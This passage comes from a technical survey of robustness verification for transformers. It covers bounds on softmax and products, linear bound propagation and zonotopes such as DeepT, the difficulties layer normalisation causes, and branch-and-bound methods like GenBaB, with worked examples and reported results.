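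Tests of the planes used three attention networks that classify MNIST digits, and the first 500 test images. On the medium-sized network at an ℓ∞ distance of 5/256, the step-by-step lines certified 30.0% of the images. Tangents to the reciprocal bounds certified 62.4%, and tangents to the two log-sum-exp versions certified 69.2% and 71.6%. On the largest network at the same distance, the lines certified 13.0% and the best tangents certified 41.2%.

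The gains on text were much smaller. For a transformer that classifies film reviews, all the methods certified the same share of inputs at the two smallest perturbation sizes. At an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1, the share rose from 45.0% to 47.2%.

The curved bounds can also be used directly in a convex solver. Wei and colleagues did this to bound how bad the predicted probabilities of an ensemble of five MNIST networks could become. At a distance of 3/256, the upper bound on the average negative log-likelihood (an error measure where lower is better) fell from 0.442 to 0.420 on 100 images. The time per image rose from 11 to 92 seconds with a general-purpose solver.

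### One plane for the whole function

*GaLileo* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) bounds the softmax without the intermediate functions. A weight rises with its own score and falls as any other score rises, so it is largest at the corner of the box where its own score is highest and all the others are lowest. The upper plane passes through the exact value at that corner and has one slope for each score. Each slope is the smaller of the slope at the corner and the average slope along the edge of the box that leaves the corner in that score's direction. The lower plane starts from the opposite corner. Handling each score separately avoids a number of cases that would grow exponentially with the length of the sentence.

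However, the formulas as printed do not always give valid bounds. In the running example, the upper plane for p_1 starts at 0.5, where the exponentials are 2, 1 and 1. Moving to the opposite corner lowers the plane by 0.167 for the first score and by 0.087 for each of the other two, which leaves 0.16. The exponentials there are 1, 2 and 2, so the true weight is 0.2, above the upper bound. The bound fails because the effects of changing each score separately do not sum to the effect of changing them all together. Changing the scores one at a time from the starting corner lowers the weight by 0.167, 0.1 and 0.1, for a total of 0.367, but changing them together lowers it by only 0.3.

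The paper's certified radii are therefore proofs only if the implementation differs from the printed formulas. On 10 sentences per dataset, the radii were 1.00 to 2.91 times as large as those from Shi and colleagues' verifier, with a similar running time. The abstract gives a maximum of 3.24, which does not appear in the table. The gains were smallest on three-layer models trained on SST, at no more than 9%, and largest on six-layer models trained on Yelp.

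### The exact minimum over a score box

All of these methods bound each weight and then combine the bounds. But a verifier working backwards from the margin only needs a lower bound on one linear combination of the weights p_j, c_1p_1 + … + c_Kp_K, whose coefficients c_j come from the values and the later layers. *Vertex-Softmax* minimises this sum directly and exactly over the score box.

Write y_j for exp(s_j). The quantity to minimise is

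R = (c_1y_1 + … + c_Ky_K) / (y_1 + … + y_K).

Hold every exponential fixed except y_i. Let A be the rest of the numerator and D the rest of the denominator, so that R = (c_iy_i + A)/(y_i + D). The derivative with respect to y_i is

(c_iD − A) / (y_i + D)².

The numerator of this derivative does not contain y_i, so the derivative's sign does not change as y_i varies. R is therefore increasing, decreasing or constant in y_i, and one endpoint of the interval for y_i gives a value of R at least as low as any point inside it. Starting from any minimum and moving each exponential in turn to such an endpoint leads to a corner of the box with the same value of R.

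A box has 2^K corners, too many to check when the sentence is long. R is an average of the coefficients, weighted by the exponentials, so raising y_j pulls R towards c_j. R is therefore smallest when the exponentials with coefficients below R are as high as possible and those with coefficients above R are as low as possible.

Let ρ be the minimum of R on the box. Since R is never below ρ, the sum of (c_j − ρ)y_j is never negative, and it is zero where R reaches its minimum. A point that minimises R therefore also minimises this sum. Each y_j in the sum can be chosen separately, so it takes its upper bound if c_j < ρ, its lower bound if c_j > ρ, and either if c_j = ρ.

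We don't know ρ in advance, but once the coefficients are sorted from lowest to highest, the high exponentials come first. Anywhere from 0 to K exponentials can be high, so there are K + 1 candidates. Running totals make each candidate quick to evaluate, so sorting is the slowest step and the total time grows as K log K.

In the running example the coefficients are −1, 0 and 1, and the candidates are:

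- exponentials 1, 1, 1: (−1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0
- exponentials 2, 1, 1: (−2 + 0 + 1)/4 = −0.25
- exponentials 2, 2, 1: (−2 + 0 + 1)/5 = −0.2
- exponentials 2, 2, 2: (−2 + 0 + 2)/6 = 0

The minimum is −0.25, compared with −0.28 from the log-sum-exp planes and −0.3 from separate intervals.

### How much the exact minimum helps

The verifier Vertex-CROWN combines this step with bounds on the scores from CROWN. The first tests used classifiers with one attention layer followed by a linear layer. Their inputs were MNIST images cut into patches, with each patch as a token. The certified shares below count only correctly classified images, up to 1,000 per training run for the two-class model with 16 tokens and up to 500 for the other models.

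| Task | ℓ∞ distance | CROWN | Vertex-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros against ones, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| Zeros against ones, 16 tokens | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| Zeros against ones, 49 tokens | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| All ten digits, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| All ten digits, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

The gains are large with two classes, but telling zeros from ones is about the easiest task in MNIST. With all ten digits, the better bound still fails to certify most images at 0.02 and nearly all of them at 0.03.

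Further tests used a full transformer block, with a residual connection and a small feedforward network after the attention layer. For each rival class, the verifier computed both the ordinary CROWN bound and the new one and kept the higher. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small images of clothing, certified accuracy at a distance of 0.02 rose from 5.6% to 14.0%, or from 28 to 70 of the 500 test cases (100 for each of five trained models). The models classified only 70.8% of the unperturbed images correctly, which limits what any verifier could certify. For a narrower model, certified accuracy rose from 9.6% to 25.2%. On greyscale CIFAR-10 images at a distance of 0.01, it rose from 0.4% to 2.6%.

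In a similar block trained on MNIST, the combined method took 1.13 seconds per image, compared with 0.11 seconds for CROWN alone. Sorting and checking the candidates took about 0.02% of the 1.13 seconds, and computing bounds for the scores, values and later layers took nearly all the rest.

*Vertex-Softmax* also directly compares the exact minimum with two of the earlier relaxations. On random score boxes with 4 to 128 scores, the exact minimum gave a higher average lower bound than the log-sum-exp planes at every length. With 4 scores, it certified 18.0% of 600 trials, against 12.8% for the planes. With 32 or more, neither method certified anything. GaLileo's code isn't public, so the comparison with it used a reimplementation, which certified 16.5% of the trials with 4 scores.

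The strongest competitors were alpha-CROWN, which is CROWN with tuned slopes, and branch and bound, with a limit of 600 seconds per case. Two of the comparisons used 24 trials each, on small attention blocks with four tokens:

| Width, distance | Alpha-CROWN | Branch and bound | Vertex-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16, 0.05 | 12 of 24 | 12 of 24 | 15 of 24 |
| 32, 0.03 | 6 of 24 | 7 of 24 | 12 of 24 |

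Vertex-CROWN took about 0.04 seconds per trial, alpha-CROWN took under 2 seconds, and branch and bound averaged 268 and 395 seconds. Most of the cases that branch and bound failed to certify ended undecided, so more time might have settled some of them.

On a block with several attention heads and a residual connection, alpha-CROWN certified 41.0% of cases at a distance of 0.03, compared with 33.7% for Vertex-CROWN. At 0.05, alpha-CROWN certified 6.7% and Vertex-CROWN 16.3%. The order may reverse because any plane fits the softmax poorly over wider score boxes, however well its slope is tuned, while the exact minimum has no such gap.

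All of these models have at most one transformer block, and none uses layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers at each position in most practical transformers. The experiments therefore don't show how much of the gain would remain in a deeper model, where the score boxes grow with every layer.

### What a score box leaves out

The exact minimum of R over the box is the best lower bound that any method can prove from the coefficients and separate score limits alone. A higher bound would exceed the value of R at some point that those limits allow. Proving a tighter bound therefore requires information that the verifier discards before it reaches the softmax.

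The score box does not record how the scores move together. If the three scores in the running example always rise and fall by the same amount, the weights stay at 1/3 and p_3 − p_1 is always 0. The box still contains the corner with exponentials 2, 1 and 1, so the lower bound on p_3 − p_1 is −0.25.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues preserve such links by writing each score as a polynomial in shared noise terms, one for each input coordinate. They certify a different property, namely which position receives the most attention. Since the largest weight always belongs to the largest score, they can ignore the softmax and check the sign of each difference between scores. Subtracting the polynomials first cancels their common terms. In the first layer of a small model, they tested 160 cases at each perturbation size. Their method certified a share of these cases that was between 7.5 and just over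 40 percentage points higher than CROWN's. In deeper layers, their implementation estimates part of the error from 30 sampled points and multiplies the estimate by a safety factor, so those results are not proofs.

Treating scores and values separately also makes the bound looser. Suppose there are two positions, and an input t between −1 and 1 controls the first. Before weighting, the first position contributes t to the margin and the second contributes 0. The exponentials of their scores are 2^t and 1. The worst input is t = −1, which gives the first position a weight of 1/3 and a weighted contribution of −1/3. Vertex-CROWN fixes the first position's coefficient at its lowest value, −1, and then looks for the worst scores, which gives that position a weight of 2/3 and a bound of −2/3. No single input reaches this bound, because it combines the value at t = −1 with the score at t = 1.

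Vertex-CROWN's lower bound can also be loose because it minimises each row (the weights that one position assigns) separately and adds the results. For example, if one row contributes t and another −t, with t between −1 and 1, their sum is always 0, but the separate minima add up to −2.

*Vertex-Softmax* reports how much each source of looseness contributes to the gap in a few attention models small enough to compare the bound with a dense grid of inputs. With one row, the bound was 0.205 too low on average, of which 0.157 came from bounding the values separately and 0.048 from the score box. With two rows and a residual connection, the gap was 0.379, of which 0.151 came from minimising the rows separately. In a model with a ReLU layer after the attention, relaxing that layer alone added 0.625 to the gap.

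## Carrying bounds through a whole transformer: linear functions and zonotopes

The bounds for products and for the softmax each enclose one operation, given intervals for its inputs. Even a small transformer performs hundreds of thousands of these operations, and a verifier has to combine their bounds into a single lower bound on the margin. Shi and colleagues combine them with linear functions, as CROWN does for feedforward networks. *Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) uses zonotopes, sets described by a centre plus shared noise terms.

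### The cost of dependence between positions

Shi and colleagues divide a transformer into m sub-layers. Each sub-layer applies a linear map, a one-variable function such as ReLU, or an attention operation, and produces a vector for each of the n positions in the sentence. To bound the vector at one position by linear functions of an earlier sub-layer's output, the verifier needs a coefficient matrix for each position in that sub-layer that can influence the vector.

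Attention lets each of the n positions influence every other, which gives n² pairs of positions. CROWN starts a backward pass at each of the m sub-layers and runs it through all the earlier ones, so the number of matrices grows as m²n². For 20 words and 30 sub-layers, there are 400 pairs of positions and 465 pairs of sub-layers, which require 186,000 matrices. If each vector has 256 entries, the matrices for the lower bounds alone hold about 12 billion coefficients.

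A forward pass needs far fewer matrices. It bounds each quantity directly by linear functions of the perturbed word embeddings and updates these functions one operation at a time, from queries and keys to scores, attention weights, and finally the layer's output. Each position in each sub-layer needs coefficients only for the perturbed words, so the number of matrices grows as mn. The matrices get wider with every additional perturbed word, so the saving is largest when only one or two words change.

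Shi and colleagues combine the two directions in a method that later papers call CROWN-BaF, for "backward and forward". It works forward through attention and backward through everything else. Linear maps and ReLUs treat each position separately, so the backward passes only have to link a position to itself. When a backward pass reaches the output of an attention layer, the verifier substitutes the linear functions of the embeddings that the forward pass stored. The number of matrices now grows as m²n, and in the example it is about 9,300, plus 600 for the forward pass.

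### What a forward pass loses

Let h = ReLU(x) for x in [−1, 1], and let the next layer compute u = h + 1 and v = h. The margin u − v is always 1. A backward pass starts from u − v and substitutes h + 1 for u and h for v. The two copies of h cancel before the verifier relaxes the ReLU, so the bound is exactly 1.

A forward pass first relaxes h, bounding it below by the line x and above by the chord (x + 1)/2, and then uses these to compute u ≥ x + 1 and v ≤ (x + 1)/2. Subtracting gives a lower bound on the margin of (x + 1)/2, and the minimum of this bound is 0. The bound fails because it replaces h with the lower line in u and with the chord in v, although h has the same value in both.

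Shi and colleagues track the difference between the upper and lower coefficients through the layers. In a forward pass, each layer multiplies this difference by the absolute values of its weights, so the difference can only accumulate. A backward pass multiplies by the weights themselves, so positive and negative contributions can cancel.

They measured the effect using models with hidden sizes cut by 75%, because the fully backward version required too many computing resources for their full-size models. The table gives the mean certified ℓ2 radius for a change to one word and the computation time in seconds.

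| Version | Yelp radius | Yelp time | SST radius | SST time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward throughout | 0.599 | 12.4 | 0.366 | 12.6 |
| Backward throughout | 0.947 | 140.4 | 0.439 | 178.8 |
| Combined | 0.946 | 26.0 | 0.439 | 24.3 |

The combined version gives almost the same bounds as the fully backward one, in a fifth of the time or less. But the gap may be larger in deep models. The forward pass starts with no error in the first attention layer, where the queries, keys and values are exact linear functions of the embeddings, but in later layers it starts from bounds that are already loose.

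### Residual connections and other architectures

A residual connection adds a layer's input back to its output, so the result is x + f(x). Interval bounds on this sum can be too wide because they ignore that both terms depend on x. If x lies in [−1, 1] and f(x) = −0.5x, the sum is 0.5x and lies in [−0.5, 0.5], but adding the two intervals gives [−1.5, 1.5]. Linear bounds add the coefficients 1 and −0.5 instead, which gives the exact range. Each transformer layer normally has two residual connections, so a verifier that used only intervals would lose precision this way twice per layer.

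Shi and colleagues worked out the order of forward and backward steps by hand for one architecture. auto_LiRPA, a software library released in 2020, does this automatically for any model that can be written as a computation graph, a diagram whose nodes are operations and whose arrows show where each result is used. Each type of operation has its own bounding rules, and the library applies them in the order given by the graph. If several later operations use the same result, as happens with the input to a residual connection, the backward pass sums the coefficients from all of them before continuing.

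The user can also mix methods. One fast option is to compute all the intermediate intervals with interval arithmetic and run a backward pass only for the final outputs. The backward pass takes roughly as long as computing one gradient for each output. The α,β-CROWN verifier uses auto_LiRPA for its bounds.

### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation rescales the vector x at each position to

w(x − μ)/σ + b,

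where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's entries, and w and b are learned. Subtracting the mean is linear and causes no error. Dividing by σ is the hard part, because the verifier has to bound the square of each deviation from the mean, then the square root of the average square, then the reciprocal of that root.

The problem arises when a deviation's interval contains zero, because the linear lower bound on its square is then 0. For example, the vector (1, 1, −1, −1) has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If it can change by an ℓ2 distance of up to 1.2, each deviation can move by about 1.04, which is enough to reach zero, so all four squares get a lower bound of 0. But no allowed change can bring all four deviations to zero at once. The vector of deviations has length 2 before the change and at least 0.8 after it, so σ never falls below 0.4.

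The formula for σ also contains a small smoothing constant under the square root, which prevents division by zero. BERT sets this constant to 10⁻¹², which makes the relaxed lower bound on σ one millionth. The verifier's upper bound on 1/σ is therefore one million, while the true maximum is 2.5.

Shi and colleagues therefore removed the division by σ and trained their models without it. They compared each certified radius with the distance to the nearest word in the vocabulary that changed the prediction. For one-layer SST models with standard layer normalisation, the mean certified ℓ2 radius was 0.013 and the nearest such word was 15.63 away, so the radius was about 0.08% of that distance. Without the division, the radius was 0.454 and the distance was 0.658, or 69%.

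The change had little effect on accuracy on these tasks. On SST, the one-layer models without the division classified 83.2% of the test sentences correctly, compared with 83.0% for the standard ones. The largest loss was half a percentage point, for two-layer models on Yelp. But a certificate covers only the model that the verifier analysed, so it gives no guarantee for a transformer with ordinary layer normalisation. Deleting the division from a trained model would change its predictions. Bonaert and colleagues, and Zhang, Shen and colleagues in *GaLileo*, made the same modification, so the radii in all three papers are for altered transformers.

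### How close the certificates come

For their main tests, Shi and colleagues used models with one to three layers and four attention heads. They perturbed one word's embedding at a time and averaged the results over the choice of word in each sentence, then over 10 correctly classified sentences of up to 32 words. The table gives ℓ2 distances.

| Data, layers | Intervals | Combined method | Nearest harmful word | Combined, as share of the distance |
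|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, 1 | 0.00027 | 0.454 | 0.658 | 69% |
| SST, 2 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.315 | 0.628 | 50% |
| SST, 3 | 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.173 | 0.590 | 29% |
| Yelp, 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 | 48% |
| Yelp, 2 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.149 | 1.103 | 14% |
| Yelp, 3 | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.072 | 1.090 | 7% |

The true safe radius lies between the certified radius and the distance to the nearest harmful word. It may be well below that distance, since an embedding that matches no word can also change the prediction. The shares in the last column therefore understate the verifier's performance.

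Interval arithmetic is too loose to be useful here. The radius it certifies shrinks by a factor of several hundred or more with each added layer, and on three-layer SST models it is about 260 million times smaller than the radius from the combined method. It also gives the same radius under the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances, because the smallest box around a ball of radius ε is the same for all three. Linear bounds depend on the distance through the dual norm. They did worst under ℓ1, where the certified radius for three-layer Yelp models was 2% of the distance to the nearest harmful word.

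When two words could change at once, the radii were roughly half as large, for example 0.083 for three-layer SST models and 0.035 for three-layer Yelp models. These tests used sentences of at most 16 words. Shi and colleagues gave no harmful-word distances for this case, because trying every pair of replacement words would have taken too long.

They also checked whether the certified radii reflect how much each word matters to the prediction. A small change to an important word's embedding should be enough to flip the prediction, so that word's certified radius should be small. SST labels each word from 0 (very negative) to 4 (very positive), so a label's distance from 2 roughly measures how much sentiment the word carries. In 100 sentences, the words with the largest certified radii, after adjusting for the length of each embedding, had an average distance of 0.01, meaning almost all were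 neutral. The words ranked least important by gradients averaged 0.40. The gap was smaller for the words ranked most important, which averaged 0.57 by certified radius and 0.47 by gradients. This test used a one-layer model, where the bounds are tightest, so it provides little evidence about radii from deeper models.

### Why the gap grows with depth

Errors compound from layer to layer, and for products the error grows quadratically with the width of the intervals. If two factors both have half-width r, the best plane differs from their product by r² at the centre of the square. Doubling r therefore quadruples the error but only doubles the range of the linear part of the bound. At small r the error hardly matters, but beyond some point it dominates and makes r much larger in the next layer. The binary search for a certified radius has to reduce ε until the error does not dominate in any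 layer.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues ran the combined method on deeper models. On SST models with vectors of 128 entries, the mean certified ℓ2 radius was 0.328 with three layers, 0.083 with six and 0.0037 with twelve. On Yelp, it fell from 0.137 with three layers to 0.0056 with six.

In Shi and colleagues' tests, the certified radius on Yelp fell by 85% between one layer and three, while the distance to the nearest harmful word barely changed. A different verifier also certifies much larger radii at the same depth, which would be impossible if the models were robust only within the smaller radii. Some of the drop could still reflect less robust models.

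### Zonotopes keep shared errors

A zonotope describes a set of vectors by a centre and a list of noise terms, each of which can take any value from −1 to 1. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* gives a geometric picture: the 2026 paper starts at the centre and moves along several fixed directions, called generators, by a limited amount in each. Suppose that

a = 3 + 2e₁ + 0.5e₂ and b = 1 + 2e₁ − 0.5e₂.

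Taken separately, a lies in [0.5, 5.5] and b in [−1.5, 3.5]. Interval arithmetic puts a − b in [−3, 7], so it cannot show that a is larger. Keeping the noise terms lets the 2e₁ in a and b cancel, which leaves a − b = 2 + e₂, in [1, 3]. The possible pairs (a, b) form a parallelogram of area 8 inside the square of area 25 that the intervals allow.

Linear maps transform a zonotope exactly, since they only have to be applied to the centre and to each generator. A nonlinear function needs a relaxation, and the error goes into a new noise term. For x = e₁ in [−1, 1], the zonotope version of ReLU is

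h = 0.25 + 0.5e₁ + 0.25e₂.

A zonotope bounds ReLU by the band between two parallel lines, the chord and a line through the origin. The lines must be parallel because a single noise term has to cover the distance between them. CROWN is more flexible because it can choose the lower line freely. For the margin 0.5 + ReLU(x) − x, the zonotope gives a lower bound of 0, the same as Fast-Lin, while CROWN gives the true minimum of 0.5.

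The error now has its own symbol, e₂, so it can cancel in later layers. If the next layer again computes u = h + 1 and v = h, both contain the same 0.25e₂, so u − v is exactly 1. Forward linear bounds gave 0 in this case. Like those bounds, a zonotope needs only one forward pass, but it keeps the cancellation that otherwise requires a backward pass.

### DeepT's multi-norm zonotopes

An ordinary zonotope can represent an ℓ∞ perturbation set exactly, because each coordinate gets its own noise term, but it cannot represent an ℓ2 ball exactly. The smallest box around an ℓ2 ball of radius r in 256 dimensions has corners 16r from the centre, so certifying the box means certifying perturbations with ℓ2 norms up to 16r instead of r.

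DeepT, the verifier of Bonaert and colleagues, solves this with a multi-norm zonotope. It has two kinds of noise:

x = c + Af + Be.

The entries of e each lie between −1 and 1, as before. The entries of f jointly satisfy ‖f‖_p ≤ 1, where p is 1 or 2 to match the perturbation set. An ℓ2 ball of radius r around x₀ is then the zonotope with c = x₀, A equal to r times the identity matrix, and no B. Relaxation errors go into e because they have no joint bound.

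To find the interval for a quantity, the verifier adds the dual norm of its coefficients on f to the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients on e. Suppose a score has coefficients 3 and 4 on two perturbed coordinates. It can move by at most 7 with a box, 5 with a shared ℓ2 budget, and 4 with a shared ℓ1 budget.

**Dot products.** Write a query entry as c₁ + u₁ and a key entry as c₂ + u₂, where c₁ and c₂ are the centres and u₁ and u₂ contain all the noise. Their product is

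c₁c₂ + c₁u₂ + c₂u₁ + u₁u₂.

The first three terms are constant or linear in the noise, so the zonotope represents them exactly. Only u₁u₂ needs a relaxation. DeepT's fast version bounds the total size of the quadratic part using norms. A slower, more precise version handles the products of individual noise terms, so it can use the fact that e₁² is never negative.

The two bounds differ when a query entry and a key entry both equal the same t = e₁. The coarse bound puts their product, e₁², in [−1, 1], which is no better than the best plane. The precise bound puts it in [0, 1], reaching the true minimum of 0, which no plane can. With 64 such entries and the usual scaling, the lower bound on the score rises from −8 to 0. According to the code repository, eth-sri's *DeepT*, the experiments with the fast version can run on a graphics card with 11 GB of memory, while the full set needs 24 GB.

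**Softmax.** DeepT writes each softmax weight as 1/D, where D depends only on differences between scores. Noise shared by two scores cancels when one is subtracted from the other, before any exponential is applied, so the zonotope keeps dependencies between scores that a box would lose.

The exponentials and the reciprocal still need relaxations, and these can fail if the scores vary widely. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that the computed range for the denominator can then include zero, although the true denominator is always above 1. The reciprocal has no finite bound in that case. The paper avoids the division by computing the logarithm of the sum instead. Shi and colleagues prevent the same failure in their linear bounds by placing the tangent point of each exponential less than 1 above the lower end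 of the score's interval, which keeps the tangent positive throughout the interval. For intervals wider than 2, this rules out the midpoint, which they would otherwise prefer.

**Weights that sum to one.** Because each weight gets its own relaxation errors, the zonotope also contains combinations that do not add up to 1. Take two weights:

p₁ = 0.5 + 0.2e₁ + 0.1e₂ and p₂ = 0.5 − 0.2e₁ + 0.1e₃.

Their sum is 1 + 0.1(e₂ + e₃), which ranges from 0.8 to 1.2. DeepT constrains the sum to be 1, which here means e₃ = −e₂. Substituting this into p₂ removes a noise term and makes the sum exactly 1. If both positions have the same value v, the attention output is now exactly v, instead of anything from 0.8v to 1.2v. The constraint can also narrow the range of a noise term. If the centres had added up to 1.1, then e₂ + e₃ would have to be −1, so neither term could be positive.

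**Merging noise terms.** Every relaxation adds a noise term, and a layer with four heads computes 1,600 attention weights for a 20-word sentence. Each term may need a coefficient for every entry of every position's vector, so memory would soon run out. DeepT keeps the most important terms and, in each quantity, replaces the rest with one new term whose coefficient is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients it replaces.

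Merging noise terms this way is sound, but it discards correlations. Suppose a contains 0.1e₂ + 0.05e₃ and b contains −0.1e₂ + 0.05e₃. After merging, a contains 0.15e₄ and b contains 0.15e₅. Their separate intervals are unchanged, but this noise can now move a − b by up to 0.3 instead of 0.2. Keeping more terms gives tighter bounds but uses more memory.

Noise terms can make certification fail even with a more expressive method. Zhang, Huang and colleagues, who certify which position receives the most attention, first passed polynomial zonotopes through a toy transformer with four layers and four positions. At a perturbation size of 0.005, they certified 12.5% of cases at the second layer and none at the third. At 0.01, they certified none at either layer. They attribute this to the growing number of independent noise terms, which multiply each other in the next layer's scores, so they switched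 to the sampled error estimate for deeper layers.

### Is DeepT 28 times better or no better?

Bonaert and colleagues report that DeepT's average certified radii are 28 times larger than the previous state of the art. Huang and colleagues write that DeepT is more efficient than the method of Shi and colleagues but does not outperform it. Both comparisons are with Shi and colleagues' 2020 paper, which contains several versions of the method, and the two claims almost certainly refer to different versions.

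According to the DeepT repository, its experiments run CROWN-BaF, the combined version, alongside DeepT-Fast. But Huang and colleagues describe the 2020 method as backward propagation repeated until it reaches the input, which matches the fully backward version. *GaLileo* also calls DeepT slower than CROWN-BaF, while Huang and colleagues call DeepT faster than their baseline, and both can be true only if the baselines differ.

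The baselines' running times fit this reading. On three-layer models, Huang and colleagues' baseline took up to 21 seconds for each of the roughly 15 checks in a binary search, while CROWN-BaF finished whole searches in 5 to 8 seconds in the *GaLileo* tests. Different hardware and model sizes could explain part of this gap, but probably not all of it.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues tested both CROWN-BaF and DeepT on Yelp models with vectors of 128 entries. Under the ℓ2 distance they found:

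| Layers | CROWN-BaF radius | DeepT radius | Ratio | CROWN-BaF time | DeepT time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.137 | 0.194 | 1.4 | 5.6 s | 24.1 s |
| 6 | 0.0056 | 0.088 | 16 | 26.8 s | 48.4 s |

DeepT's advantage over CROWN-BaF grows quickly with depth, so an average of 28 is plausible for deep models but would be misleading for shallow ones. This growth is to be expected, because CROWN-BaF loses some shared dependence in its forward pass through each attention layer, while DeepT's noise terms preserve much of it through to the end.

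The radius also seems to shrink less with depth for the fully backward version than for the combined one. From one layer to three on Yelp, the mean ℓ2 radius fell by 85% for the combined version and by 58% for the fully backward version that Huang and colleagues used as a baseline. The two sets of tests used different trained models and sentences, so this comparison is only suggestive. Huang and colleagues also give no figures for DeepT, so their results don't show how close it comes to full backward propagation at a given depth.

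DeepT slows the loss of precision but does not stop it. On twelve-layer Yelp models, Zhang, Shen and colleagues measured a mean ℓ2 radius of 0.025, about an eighth of the radius with three layers. Each search took nearly two minutes.

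## Exact answers for transformers by splitting cases and by solvers

Branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks because no relaxation is needed once every unstable neuron has been split. Products, exponentials and reciprocals stay curved after any number of splits, so splitting reduces the relaxation error but never removes it. For example, the chord of the exponential over [0, 1] is up to 0.21 too high. After a split at 0.5, the two new chords are up to 0.04 and 0.07 too high.

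A smaller error may be enough for a proof. Take a single input t in [−1, 1] and the margin

m(t) = t² − (2/3)t + 1/9 + δ = (t − 1/3)² + δ,

where t² comes from multiplying a query entry and a key entry that both equal t. The true minimum is δ, at t = 1/3. Suppose the verifier encloses the product with the best available plane and always cuts the interval in the middle. Intervals that do not contain 1/3 get an exact bound. The one that does, with width w, gets the bound δ − 2w²/9, so each cut reduces the error to a quarter. Certifying the margin takes four cuts if δ is 0.01 and seven if δ is 0.0001. If δ is exactly zero, the search never ends.

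The maximum number of cases depends only on the number of unstable neurons for a ReLU network, but for a smooth function it also depends on how close the margin comes to zero. It also grows quickly with the number of uncertain quantities, since halving the range of each of d quantities multiplies the number of cases by 2^d.

### How GenBaB chooses and evaluates a split

GenBaB, the method of Shi, Jin and colleagues, extends branch and bound to any model that can be written as a computation graph. It first runs linear bound propagation and splits the problem into cases only if that fails. It then keeps a pool of unresolved cases, each with its own lower and upper bounds on the intermediate values, and processes them in batches on a GPU.

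GenBaB splits the ranges of inputs to nonlinear operations, and one split can tighten the bounds on several operations at once. In attention, for example, a query entry is multiplied by the matching key entry at every position, so halving the query entry's range tightens the bounds on all of these products.

Running a full backward pass for every candidate would take too long, so GenBaB estimates the benefit. Splitting a quantity z changes only the relaxations of the operations that use z directly. The verifier recomputes these for each half of the interval and reuses the stored coefficients for everything after them. This gives a bound of the form

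margin ≥ A·z + c.

GenBaB now replaces z with a linear function of the input, which it saved during the initial run, and takes the worst case over the perturbation set. This avoids continuing the backward pass through the earlier layers. BaBSR, an older rule for ReLU networks, ignores the term A·z at this stage.

Before verifying any inputs, GenBaB builds a table of points at which to split a nonlinear function's input range. For each pair of lower and upper limits on a grid from −5 to 5, it tries many points and keeps the one that leaves the smallest total area between the upper and lower bounds on the two pieces. For an exponential, this point is to the right of the middle, because the curve bends more sharply there. For a product, the best point is the middle of one factor's range, and splitting there halves the volume between the bounding planes. Building the table for a vision transformer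 took 746 seconds, but GenBaB does this only once per model.

To recompute the bound for each half of a split, the verifier narrows the interval for z, adds the split condition to the objective with a multiplier, as in Beta-CROWN, and runs a backward pass. If the new lower bound on the margin is positive, that case is verified. Otherwise it goes back into the pool.

GenBaB does not recompute the intervals of any other quantities, which saves a lot of time. But a split in one attention layer does not narrow the score intervals in the next, so the softmax there stays loosely bounded until the search splits that softmax's inputs.

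These choices mattered in tests on a feedforward network with GELU activations, a smooth alternative to ReLU that many transformers use. The network had four layers of 100 neurons, and the test set contained 100 CIFAR-10 images that plain CROWN could not certify. Tuned bounds without splitting certified 44 of them. Splitting at the midpoint, with a generalised BaBSR rule to choose which quantity to split, certified 64. Using GenBaB's rule instead raised this to 74, and adding its table of splitting points raised it to 82.

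### Most of the gain on vision transformers comes from ReLUs

The four vision transformers that α,β-CROWN could barely certify without splitting also contain ReLUs in the feedforward part of each layer. Shi, Jin and colleagues compared splitting only these ReLUs with splitting any nonlinear operation. The table shows the number of images certified at an ℓ∞ distance of 1/255, with a limit of 300 seconds per image.

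| Layers, heads | Images tested | No splitting | ReLUs only | GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | 67 | 1 | 47 | 49 |
| 1, 6 | 92 | 3 | 70 | 72 |
| 2, 3 | 72 | 11 | 63 | 65 |
| 2, 6 | 69 | 7 | 55 | 56 |

In total, GenBaB certified 242 of 300 images, compared with 22 without splitting. DeepT, which does not split, certified 2. But GenBaB certified 235 when it split only the ReLUs, so also splitting products, exponentials and divisions added just seven images.

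That ability matters more in models without ReLUs. On a four-layer network with sine activations, GenBaB raised the number of certified images from 4 to 60 out of 100. Attention may benefit less because its error is spread over very many products, so each split removes only a small part of it.

GenBaB also certified more images than the curved softmax bounds of Wei and colleagues on their three MNIST attention networks. At an ℓ∞ distance of 0.02, it certified 450, 455 and 232 of 500 images, while the curved bounds certified 406, 358 and 206. On the largest network, an attack found counterexamples for only 18 images, which leaves 250 undecided.

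### Replacing the softmax with sparsemax

Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers More Robust?*, changed the model to make it easier to verify exactly. They replaced the softmax with sparsemax, which also turns scores into weights that add up to 1 but is piecewise linear:

p_i = max(s_i − τ, 0),

where the threshold τ is chosen to make the weights add up to 1. For the scores 1, 0.6 and −0.5, τ is 0.3 and the weights are 0.7, 0.3 and 0. A softmax would give 0.53, 0.35 and 0.12.

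As long as the same positions have positive weights, τ and the weights are linear functions of the scores. The solver therefore has to work out which positions those are. After sorting the scores from highest to lowest, the k-th score gets a positive weight exactly when

1 + k × (k-th score) > sum of the k highest scores.

In the example, the first two scores pass (2 > 1 and 2.2 > 1.6) and the third fails (−0.5 < 1.1). Liao and colleagues represent the sorting order and the result of each test with variables that can only be 0 or 1. The products of queries with keys and of weights with values become quadratic constraints. The result is a mixed-integer quadratically constrained programme, which they give to the commercial solver Gurobi.

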